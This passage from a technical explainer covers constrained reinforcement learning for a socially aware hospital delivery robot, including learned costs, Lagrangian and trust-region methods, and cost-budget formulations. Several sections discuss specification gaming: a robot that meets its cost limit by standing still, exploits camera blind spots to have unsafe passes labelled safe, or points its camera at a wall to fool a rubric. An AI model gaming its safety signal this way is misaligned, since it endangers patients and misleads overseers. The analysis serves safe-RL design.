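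If nothing is forbidden, the porter would wait only 12 per cent of the time, and the chance of ten waits in a row is less than one in a billion. If squeezing past is forbidden, that chance is about 62 per cent, so the demonstrations are excellent evidence that some constraint exists. But if the detour is also forbidden, the chance rises to 100 per cent. The best-fitting constraint therefore bans a harmless detour just because the porter never took it. Such a method needs a preference for constraints that forbid little, and the demonstrations can't determine how strong that preference should be.

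The porter's ten waits leave the ban on squeezing past ambiguous, because they are equally consistent with "don't pass within a metre of a person", "don't overtake anyone in uniform" and "don't drive through narrow gaps". Watching the porter squeeze past an unattended trolley would rule out the narrow-gap rule. The cost and the budget also can't be determined separately, because doubling both leaves the same policies feasible.

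Ye and colleagues studied the problem for physical limits rather than norms. In their simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn quickly. A third robot watches them and then replaces the healthy one. Ye and colleagues point out that an action the faulty robot never takes may be impossible for it or merely unnecessary. The healthy robot may also compensate, which hides the fault. Their method therefore scores each candidate limit by how well it explains the movements of both robots. With this method, the third robot performed nearly as well as one that knew the true limits.

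That is encouraging, but norms are probably harder to infer. The method selected from a fixed list of between 172 and 2,665 candidates, depending on the task, and nobody has such a list for hospital manners. People also often break norms, whereas a joint never exceeds its physical limit. The point about compensation applies to norms too. If the porter passes the nurse at a metre because she stepped back, a robot that watches only the porter will learn the wrong lesson about who gives way.

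An inferred cost covers only the norm violations that the demonstrators were tempted to commit. A porter never walks between a patient and her drip stand, because he doesn't fit. A small robot does fit, and if the learned cost there happens to be 0, it can take that shortcut without penalty. An inferred cost also can't penalize a robot for staying where it starts. Every demonstration begins at the loading bay, so no constraint consistent with the demonstrations can forbid being there.

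### Labels on recorded runs

People can also judge what the robot does, which avoids the problem of demonstrators whose bodies differ from the robot's. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method for this, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator sees a whole run, the program cuts it into segments of equal length, and the evaluator marks each segment safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

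Training needs a cost for each step, though, and an unsafe label doesn't show which step made the segment unsafe. The direct solution is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the whole segment is safe. On long segments, the product becomes so small that learning is unstable. With a hundred steps, each 95 per cent likely to be safe, it is about 0.6 per cent.

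RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains a classifier on the individual steps. Many of the copied labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe segment are harmless. But a harmless step will usually appear in safe segments as well, and an unsafe step never does if the evaluator makes no mistakes. The best estimate for a given situation is

probability of being safe = (times seen in safe segments) / (times seen in all segments)

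and the cost is 1 if this is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the evaluator labels runs of our robot. A stretch of empty corridor appears in 95 safe segments and 5 unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.95 and its cost is 0. A close pass appears only in unsafe segments, so its cost is 1. The spot just before the nurses' station, where the robot is still a good distance from everybody, appears in 10 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, because a close pass usually follows. Its estimate is 0.25, so its cost is also 1, although the robot has done nothing wrong there.

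This error is always an overestimate of the cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and cover every situation, a policy that stays within the budget on the learned cost also does so on the true one. However, the robot may become too cautious. In one test, raising the budget by a constant to offset the overestimate improved performance, but the constant needs tuning, and the guarantee no longer holds if it is too large. Shorter segments reduce the error, but only one-step segments are certain to remove it.

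To save time, the program shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough situations not found in any labelled run. As training goes on, the robot encounters fewer new situations, so the number of queries falls. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and worked better than four other ways of choosing runs with a budget of 2,000 queries.

In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF achieved at least roughly 80 per cent of the performance of the best robot trained with the true cost. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, its average cost was 35.08 and its reward was nearly the same as that of the robot trained with the true cost. A cost learned with a very simple simulated robot also worked for a four-legged one without new labels, which would be useful to a hospital replacing its robots.

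We should be cautious about these results for two reasons. First, the segments in the obstacle and driving tasks were one step long, so an evaluator would have had to judge every step. The small obstacles came and went too quickly for longer segments, and an untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe. A close pass in a corridor is also brief, so our robot would probably need short segments too. Second, no people took part. A script produced all the labels from the true cost, so they were perfectly consistent and unaffected by boredom.

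With a human evaluator, the robot could lower its recorded cost without behaving better. If people watch through a ceiling camera that can't see behind the curtains, they'll mark close passes there as safe. Once more than half of the segments with such a pass are labelled safe, its cost becomes 0, and the robot can crowd patients behind curtains without penalty. The classifier can also be wrong about situations that nobody has labelled, which is why RLSF looks for new ones. Overestimated costs make the robot too cautious. If the whole area around the nurses' station costs 1, the lowest-cost policy is to stay away from it, even when the robot has samples to deliver there.

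### Scores from a vision-language model

A vision-language model doesn't get tired, and it may already have learned something about how people behave around one another. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested whether an existing model could signal when a simulated car was about to collide with something. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

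In this method, the cost still comes from the simulator, which records one for each actual collision, and the budget applies to that cost. CLIP adds a small bonus to the reward when images match descriptions of good driving. It also measures how well images match descriptions of bad driving, and the average match helps determine the Lagrange multiplier, the weight that training places on cost.

The results depended on the setting. A catastrophe here means an episode with a total cost of more than 100, four times the budget.

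| Driving simulation | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP clearly improved results only on the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. Nine of the ten matched training runs had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 percentage points. On the easy setting, CLIP made things worse in all three runs, and Tetteh and Fleming couldn't find out why.

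They found that CLIP gave no advance warning of collisions. On a racing simulation, they compared moments shortly before a collision with other moments, looking between 1 and 40 steps ahead. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a score is higher at a randomly chosen moment before a collision than at a randomly chosen other moment. A useless score gets 0.5. All 96 CLIP results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so even the score for "about to crash" tended to be *lower* before a crash. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. They didn't run this test on MetaDrive, so CLIP might conceivably do better there.

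The average that fed into the multiplier could not have served as a warning, because averaging over 20,000 steps discards the order of events. It also changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004. The improvement on the hard setting must therefore have come from the bonus.

Tetteh and Fleming think that less active driving may explain part of the improvement with the bonus. In 28.6 per cent of the hard episodes with CLIP, the car recorded no cost but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. The bonus was close to full strength at most of the sampled steps, so a car could collect it just by keeping the episode going. The merchant in the restraining-bolt example lingered among bandits for the same reason. Nobody has tested whether the cars were prolonging episodes in this way.

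The problem is even clearer in the racing simulation, where a lower cost mostly meant that the car had driven less. The car did not complete any of the route's seven stages in any of the 1,000 test episodes. Across six training methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation of 0.978, although two methods account for much of that.

A robot in the corridor could satisfy its cost limit by standing still. Designers can guard against this by adding a second cost of 1 for every sample the robot fails to deliver on time, with its own small budget that a robot standing still would exceed. At a minimum, anyone who publishes a robot's cost should also publish how many deliveries it completed.

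### A rubric for every frame

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. The safety signal for each step comes from a rubric instead of from the simulator. For each camera frame, a separate vision-language model scores five things from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most severe: how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), whether they are touching (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden from view (2), and how little room there is to manoeuvre (3).

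The weighted answers add up to a severity between 0 and 19. For example, a frame with answers of 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 has a severity of 4 + 2 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 8.2. The method learns which severities count as unsafe from one yes/no label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. A standard statistical fit then converts severity into a margin that is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.

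Another network, the safety critic, learns from these margins to estimate the worst moment ahead. When the critic predicts that the robot will stay safe, training improves the policy only for reward, and otherwise only for safety. Tayal and Nambi call this gating. The usual constrained approach instead weighs reward against cost at every step.

In five simulations, they compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, an earlier method that trains such models under a cost limit. In four of these, they also replaced the rubric with a yes/no collision signal. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, and cost is the average per episode.

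| Simulated task | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA, yes/no signal: success / cost | ShieldVLA, rubric: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car seen from above | 0.22 / 2.66 | – | 0.32 / 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot, past an obstacle to a ball | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.31 / 2.80 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Household robot, reaching a place | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.65 / 1.60 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching an object | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.60 / 7.14 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
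| Robot arm, reaching past a cylinder | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.25 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

With the rubric, ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in every task. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but the figures in the table give about 55 per cent if one compares total costs and about 47 per cent if one averages the five reductions. The success rate was 13 percentage points higher on average.

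The graded signal didn't always do better than the yes/no signal. For the wheeled robot and the arm, the yes/no signal led to much lower cost but also much less success. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic intervening too early when the signal changes only at a collision, so the robot avoids collisions by not completing its task. For fetching an object, the yes/no signal gave a higher success rate than the graded one, at a somewhat higher cost.

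It is also unclear how much the rubric contributed. On frames shortly before contact, its scores distinguished safe from unsafe with an AUC of only 0.512, barely better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.608 after a larger model used misjudged pairs of frames to propose two more questions. A smaller scoring model had an AUC of only 0.500 to 0.550, yet the wheeled robot trained with it did about as well, with a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59. When Tayal and Nambi kept the rubric but replaced gating with an ordinary penalty, the wheeled robot's success rate fell to 0.33, about the same as SafeVLA's, while its cost rose only to 7.80. So in that task, gating seems to account for the extra success, while the rubric and critic seem to account for most of the drop in cost.

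None of the five questions is about a norm. A designer could add "Is the robot blocking somebody's only way through?" to catch the robot that stops between two parked beds in front of a wheelchair user. This might partly address Arnold and Scheutz's doubt that written rules can capture the spirit of a norm, since the model could recognise cases that no formula lists. Neither of these 2026 studies tested this, and a model that can hardly detect when a robot is about to hit a cylinder may not be good at detecting norm violations.

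A rubric also depends on what the camera captures. The wheeled robot could drive into its simulated obstacle, and frames taken from inside the obstacle could be rated safe. The extra questions were meant to fix this failure. Our robot could cause a similar one by turning its camera to the wall as it passes a patient, or by getting so close to a bed that the picture shows only blanket.

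## How constrained policy optimisation works

Constrained policy optimisation uses the reward and cost of each step to change the policy a little at a time. Its two main families of algorithms differ in how they keep cost within the budget. Lagrangian methods, such as PPO-Lagrangian, put a weight on cost and adjust it throughout training. Trust-region methods, such as the CPO algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, limit how far each update can move the policy and, within that limit, look for a change that keeps cost under the budget.

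### A narrow pass and a wide pass

Suppose our robot meets one person per delivery and can pass in two ways. A narrow pass earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1. A wide pass earns 7 and has a cost of 0. The budget is 0.2, so on average at most one pass in five may be narrow.

If p is the probability of a narrow pass, the expected reward is 10p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + 3p, and the expected cost is p. Expected reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It takes the narrow pass 20 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 7.6.

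Lagrangian methods put reward and cost into one expression:

L(p, λ) = 7 + 3p − λ(p − 0.2)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Raising p slightly adds 3 units of reward for every λ units of weighted cost, so the two balance only at λ = 3. This value is also how much reward the robot would gain per unit of extra budget. With a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would earn 7.9.

As in the earlier waiting example, a fixed weight leads to all-or-nothing behaviour. The robot makes only narrow passes at λ = 2.9 and only wide ones at λ = 3.1. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

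### Two critics and a moving weight

A real robot's designers don't have a formula for reward and cost in terms of p, so training has to estimate everything from recorded runs. PPO-Lagrangian does this with a version of PPO, the standard algorithm from the Pac-Man tests. Each round has five steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of steps, often 20,000, and the program records the reward and cost at each one.
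2. The program averages the total cost per episode and updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)). Here η is a learning rate, which sets how fast λ moves.
3. Two neural networks, the critics, learn from the batch. One predicts future reward from a given state and the other predicts future cost.
4. The program uses the critics to give each recorded action two *advantages*. A_R is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same for cost.
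5. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely, and the others less likely.

The combined advantage is

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the robot currently passes narrowly 40 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 8.2 and its average cost is 0.4. A narrow pass then has A_R = 1.8 and A_C = 0.6. If λ is 2, the combined advantage is (1.8 − 1.2)/3 = 0.2, so narrow passes become more common. If λ is 4, it is (1.8 − 2.4)/5 = −0.12, so they become rarer.

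*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the division by 1 + λ. It prevents a large λ from producing a very large change to the policy, which could destabilise learning. λ then only shifts the balance between reward and cost, so that at λ = 3 reward has a weight of one quarter and cost has three quarters. The paper also explains why separate critics for reward and cost are better than the single critic that some earlier methods trained on reward and weighted cost together. The single critic's predictions go out of date whenever λ changes.

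PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one round. It divides each action's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio differs from 1 by more than a set amount, commonly 20 per cent, changing the probability further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty weight and warns that training can oscillate. Adding λ to an existing PPO program takes relatively little new code, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

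### Why λ overshoots

The two-pass example shows where the oscillation comes from. Let the learning rate of λ be 5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round shifts the share of narrow passes by ten percentage points in the direction the combined advantage favours. The robot starts with 40 per cent narrow passes and λ = 2.

| Batch | Narrow passes | Cost minus budget | λ after the batch | Change to the policy |
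|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | +0.2 | 3.0 | none |
| 2 | 40% | +0.2 | 4.0 | fewer narrow passes |
| 3 | 30% | +0.1 | 4.5 | fewer |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 4.5 | fewer |
| 5 | 10% | −0.1 | 4.0 | fewer |
| 6 | 0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | none |
| 7 | 0% | −0.2 | 2.0 | more |
| 8 | 10% | −0.1 | 1.5 | more |
| 9 | 20% | 0 | 1.5 | more |
| 10 | 30% | +0.1 | 2.0 | more |
| 11 | 40% | +0.2 | 3.0 | none |

Batch 11 is identical to batch 1, so the cycle repeats forever. In batch 4 the robot makes exactly the right share of narrow passes, but λ is 4.5 because of the excess in earlier batches, so the next update moves the policy away from the optimum. λ falls only while the robot is under budget, and by the time λ reaches 3, the robot has stopped making narrow passes.

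Averaged over the ten batches, the share of narrow passes and λ have the correct values, 20 per cent and 3. But a hospital installs only one policy. The policy from batch 2 crowds two people in five, while the one from batch 6 crowds nobody and earns less reward than the budget allows.

Stooke and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, with λ lagging a quarter of a cycle behind cost. Engineers know this lag from *integral control*, in which the correction depends only on accumulated error. A thermostat that worked this way would keep heating a room after it reached the right temperature, because the room had been cold for the past hour.

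λ can also be caught out by a new skill. In the four-legged robot's circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that a Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. Its cost then shot up faster than λ could follow. Starting λ at 1,000 kept costs down in two simpler tasks, but it could also substantially reduce reward.

### Limiting each step instead

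CPO has no running total. At each update it solves a small constrained problem from scratch:

maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D_KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy and π is the new one. The quantity to maximise is a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the true reward that the program can estimate from the batch. It estimates how good the new policy's actions would be in the states that the current policy visited. The cost constraint applies to the current policy's measured cost plus the expected change. Dividing by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, turns an average per step into a total for the whole run.

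A robot with a new policy will end up in different states, though. If it starts squeezing past people, it reaches the next corner earlier and meets traffic that isn't in the batch. The surrogate is therefore reliable only for policies close to the current one. The last line of the problem keeps the new policy close by limiting the KL divergence, which measures how differently two policies choose actions and is 0 when they are identical.

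In the two-pass example, suppose the robot passes narrowly 18 per cent of the time and δ is 0.01, a common setting. The KL limit would let one update raise this to about 24 per cent. The cost constraint stops it at 20 per cent, which is the optimum, and it stays there on later updates. Real training is less neat than this, because the surrogate is exact only when each delivery involves a single decision, as it does in the example.

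#### From the formula to a network

Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a policy with thousands of network weights. Achiam and colleagues replace reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current weights θ_k, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k)

subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the directions in which each increases fastest. The number c is the current cost minus the budget, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

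θ_(k+1) = θ_k + (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where μ is a second multiplier, for the KL limit. So CPO has a λ too, but it calculates the right value for each update and then discards it. The program finally checks the new policy against the batch and shortens the step until the estimated cost and the KL divergence are within their limits.

Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no permitted step can bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest allowed step that lowers cost:

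θ_(k+1) = θ_k − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

From 60 per cent narrow passes, with δ at 0.01, our robot would need about six updates to return to 20 per cent.

#### How much the bound promises

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far over budget an update can leave the policy. It applies to the exact problem, before the straight-line approximations:

J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about d + 1,400ε. A robot that broke the norm at every step would have a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07. Making δ a hundred times smaller makes the possible excess only ten times smaller.

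A stricter version of the update keeps every policy within budget if the first one is, but its steps are too small to be useful. CPO gives up that guarantee to take larger steps. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time to the cost as a safety margin. In the corridor, the cost would then start to rise before the robot came within a metre of anyone.

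CPO did well in its own tests on a simple point robot, the four-legged robot and a humanoid. Its cost went almost directly to the allowed limit, whereas the Lagrangian method, with the same limit on step size, often overshot or undershot. The safety margin removed nearly all the remaining error. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in 2019, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

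### Steering λ

Since Lagrangian methods are simple and competitive, much later work has tried to stop λ overshooting. Stooke and colleagues borrowed PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), one of the most widely used techniques in engineering. Their update is

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

where Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or 0 if cost fell. The three K's are weights. With only the integral term, this is the ordinary update.

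The proportional term responds to how far over budget the robot is now. If we repeat the trace from the table with K_P = 10 and K_I = 5, λ rises to 5 rather than 3 after the first batch. The share of narrow passes goes 40, 30, 20, 10, 20 per cent and then stays at 20, with λ at 3. Noisy costs would make this sequence less regular. The derivative term responds to rising cost before the robot reaches the limit, which the four-legged robot needed when it learned to run.

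In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped the oscillations and reduced violations over a wide range of learning rates in all four tasks the researchers studied closely. Raising the learning rate of λ also stopped the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less. The correct λ also depends on the units of reward. In our example, multiplying every reward by ten raises the correct λ from 3 to 30, and a controller tuned for 3 takes much longer to get there. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical whether rewards were ten times larger or ten times smaller.

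*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65), but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the ordinary method.

The running total can also grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that it grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. Under the rules of our table, a robot that begins with only narrow passes and λ = 0 drives λ up to 18, six times the correct value. It then takes no narrow passes for fifteen batches while λ comes back down. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average of recent excesses. This seems to create a new problem, because λ has to stay at 3 in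 our example even when there is no excess, but the average would then be zero. With weights of 10 and 5, λ could settle at 3 only if the robot stayed 0.2 over budget.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) controls λ with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of everything else that is changing the cost and offsets it. PID and the ordinary update are special cases of its formula. The paper's tests were all in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) still described the instability as a broadly recognised problem, even for methods with a single λ.

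### Projections and early penalties

PCPO, a projection method from 2020, splits CPO's update in two. It first takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost constraint. The share of our robot's passes that are narrow would rise from 18 per cent to 24 and then fall to 20. *CSPO*, a 2026 paper that introduces another method, reports a benchmark in which PCPO trained a four-legged robot to run. PCPO kept well within the cost limit, but its reward was only 1,729, compared with 3,056 for CPO.

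Penalty methods replace the changing λ with a fixed weight, η, and penalise only the part of the cost that is over budget. In our example, the penalty is η·max(0, p − 0.2). Any η above 3 makes 20 per cent the best share, because going over adds more penalty than reward and staying under gives up reward. Choosing η is much easier than choosing a fixed weight on all cost, because η only has to be large enough, although too large a value causes the excessive caution described earlier.

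Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a penalty does nothing until the robot is over the limit. Their method, IP3O, replaces the sharp corner at the limit with a smooth curve, so the robot gains a little by staying under the limit, and the gain levels off as it moves further below. They prove that this can solve the original problem if η is at least as large as the correct λ, and separately bound the error from their approximations. In our example, the smooth curve makes the robot slightly too cautious. With η = 4 and a fairly sharp curve (sharpness parameter 0.1), the best share of narrow passes is about 17 per cent instead of 20.

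### CSPO

CSPO, or constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, keeps the ordinary λ and adds a temporary correction while the robot is over budget:

effective λ = λ + αw·max(0, cost − d)

The number w is 1 divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is gentle where a small change to the network changes the cost a lot, and stronger where the cost is nearly flat. The correction resembles Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, except that it works in only one direction and its strength adjusts automatically. Because it vanishes once the robot is within budget, it doesn't change which policy is best.

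The designer chooses α, between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the excess cost that one correction is meant to remove. If our robot's cost is 0.4 and the limit is 0.2, an α of 0.3 sets a target of 0.34 and an α of 0.85 sets a target of 0.23. The researchers used 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for running tasks.

Each method was trained five times per task, for ten million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25. The table gives reward and cost near the end of training. The Point and Car robots navigate among hazards to reach a goal or a button, and the Ant and Humanoid run under a speed limit.

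| Task | CSPO: reward / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost | PID: reward / cost | CPO: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 23.79 / 23.7 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 22.58 / 26.9 |
| Point, button | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| Car, goal | 27.11 / 24.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 26.67 / 27.4 |
| Car, button | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.85 / 33.3 |
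| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,213 / 18.3 |

CSPO is the only one of the four methods that stays within the limit in every row. It earns slightly more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap in all six tasks. On a further task, with a running two-legged "half-cheetah", PID earned more than CSPO (2,798 against 2,008), and both stayed within the limit. PID's very low scores in the navigation tasks are odd given how well it did in Stooke and colleagues' tests. Different tuning may be part of the reason.

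CSPO's clearer advantage is how quickly it recovers. After going over budget in the Point goal task, it took 3.1 batches on average to get back within it, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID. It recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian in all nine tasks. However, it had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian in the Point goal task (66 compared with 112) but more in the Point button task (104 compared with 83).

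CSPO was also less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the starting value and learning rate of λ, though a starting value of 0.1 still made it too cautious. The researchers acknowledge that CSPO needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when cost is rare or changes abruptly. A yes/no cost for close passes has this problem, so the graded costs discussed earlier would probably suit CSPO better.

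### What the guarantees assume

Lagrangian methods come with proofs that training eventually reaches a good policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, sets out the usual conditions for a related method. The learning rates must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The critics must also learn faster than the policy, and the policy faster than λ, by a margin that keeps growing. The policy then converges, with probability 1, to one that is at least locally optimal. However, the Lagrangian method in Achiam and colleagues' tests used a constant learning rate for λ. The proof also requires λ to learn slowly, which Stooke and colleagues say may allow many violations during training before the penalty takes full effect.

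Many of these proofs also assume that some policy is strictly under budget. No policy can meet this condition if the budget is zero, because cost is never negative. The PPO-Lagrangian update can then never lower λ, so every violation, however small, raises it permanently.

CPO's strict guarantee holds only if the first policy is already within budget. Training normally starts from a random network, which may be well over budget. The recovery step brings the policy within budget, but the robot keeps breaking the norm until then, which is harmless in a simulator but more serious on a physical robot.

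All of the methods need accurate cost estimates, but the estimate from every batch is inexact. If our robot is exactly on budget and meets 100 people, the measured cost will typically fall between 0.12 and 0.28 by chance alone. λ then changes even though the robot is on budget, and CPO can accept a policy that is over the limit because its check uses the same batch. Faulty sensors would add errors that more data can't average out.

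Trained policies sometimes exceed their cost budget. When Tetteh and Fleming tested cars trained with PPO-Lagrangian on their hardest driving simulation, the average cost was at least 31.6, above the budget of 25, because 31.6 per cent of episodes were the catastrophes described earlier, with a cost above 100. In total, 39.2 per cent of episodes had a cost above 25, although a limit on average cost permits some such episodes. These cars had trained for one million steps, a tenth as long as the robots in the CSPO benchmark, and might have improved with more training.

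In their tests, each car also took its policy's most probable action every time, whereas in training it chose at random according to the policy's probabilities. In the two-pass example, a robot with a 20 per cent chance of passing narrowly would always pass widely in the test, for a cost of zero, and one with a 60 per cent chance would always pass narrowly and crowd everybody.

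## What a cost budget permits

The budget d in a standard CMDP limits the average total cost C of an episode, E[C] ≤ d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee a cost of at most d on every run. A robot can therefore stay within its budget on average and still do things that people nearby would never accept.

### What an average hides

A delivery robot might have a budget that allows an average of two time steps too close to someone per delivery, which is one second of crowding at two steps a second. One robot crowds somebody for one second on every delivery. Another crowds nobody on 99 deliveries, then stops beside a patient's chair for 100 seconds on the hundredth. Both average one second per delivery, so both are within budget, and if they earn the same reward, training does not favor either behavior.

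*SteinGate* (2026) describes the same problem in safety-critical tasks, where a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. One remedy is to apply the limit to each episode. *Saute RL* does this by adding the remaining budget to the robot's state and changing the reward once the budget runs out. With a one-second budget, the second robot would have a reason to leave the patient's chair once that time was up.

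### Late breaches count for less

Many algorithms also discount cost, as they do reward. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 200 counts about 13 per cent as much as one at the start (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134), so a discounted budget of 1 allows one breach at the start or seven around step 200. If the laboratory is at the end of the route, the people waiting outside it get much less protection than the patients on the ward, even though crowding them is just as much a breach.

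Designers usually think in terms of rates, such as "too close for at most 10 per cent of steps". *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a rate into a discounted budget with

d = rate × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of steps in an episode. For long episodes this is roughly rate/(1 − γ), so 10 per cent becomes a budget of 10. The formula assumes that breaches are spread evenly over the episode. On a 200-step delivery the exact budget is about 8.7, which is right for 20 evenly spaced breaches. A robot that saved them all for the end could commit 49.

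For deliveries that end, the simplest solution is not to discount cost at all.

### Four other limits

Instead of the average cost, a constraint can limit the probability of any violation, the cost in the worst share of episodes, the peak cost, or the cost in every state. The table applies each of these constraints to the two robots. C is the number of seconds of crowding in one delivery, and c is how far the robot intrudes into the one-metre zone at a given step. Both robots crowd people at a distance of 80 centimetres, so c is 0.2 metres whenever they do.

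| What is limited | Formula | One second on every delivery | 100 seconds on one delivery in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ d | 1 second | 1 second |
| Probability of any violation | P(C > 0) ≤ δ | 100% | 1% |
| Worst 5% of deliveries | CVaR₀.₀₅(C) ≤ d | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| Expected peak | E[maxₜ cₜ] ≤ b | 20 centimetres | 2 millimetres |
| Every state | c(s, a) ≤ b wherever the robot can end up | 20 centimetres | 20 centimetres |

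CVaR is *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. It is the average cost over the worst share α of episodes, and its general formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α }

For the second robot, the worst five deliveries in a hundred contain one of 100 seconds and four of zero, which gives 20.

The second robot does better under a limit on the probability of any violation, but the first does better under a limit on the worst deliveries. Choosing between these limits means deciding whether it is worse to crowd a hundred people for a second each or one person for a hundred seconds. The expected peak is less strict than it looks because it averages over deliveries, so the second robot scores only 2 millimetres. It also doesn't account for how long the crowding lasts.

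Setting any of these limits to zero rules out every close pass. When the limits are above zero, only the per-state limit holds at every step of every delivery. *FISAR* (2020) points out that a per-state limit can be rewritten as a limit on an undiscounted total by using a yes/no cost. A limit on how many times a robot may break a norm per episode can't be rewritten as a per-state limit, because nobody can divide that allowance among individual moments in advance.

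### From a count to a probability

An ordinary budget can still guarantee a low probability of violation if it is small enough. Let N now be the number of breaches in a delivery, and let V be 1 if there is at least one breach and 0 otherwise. N is a whole number, so V is never greater than N. Taking averages of both gives

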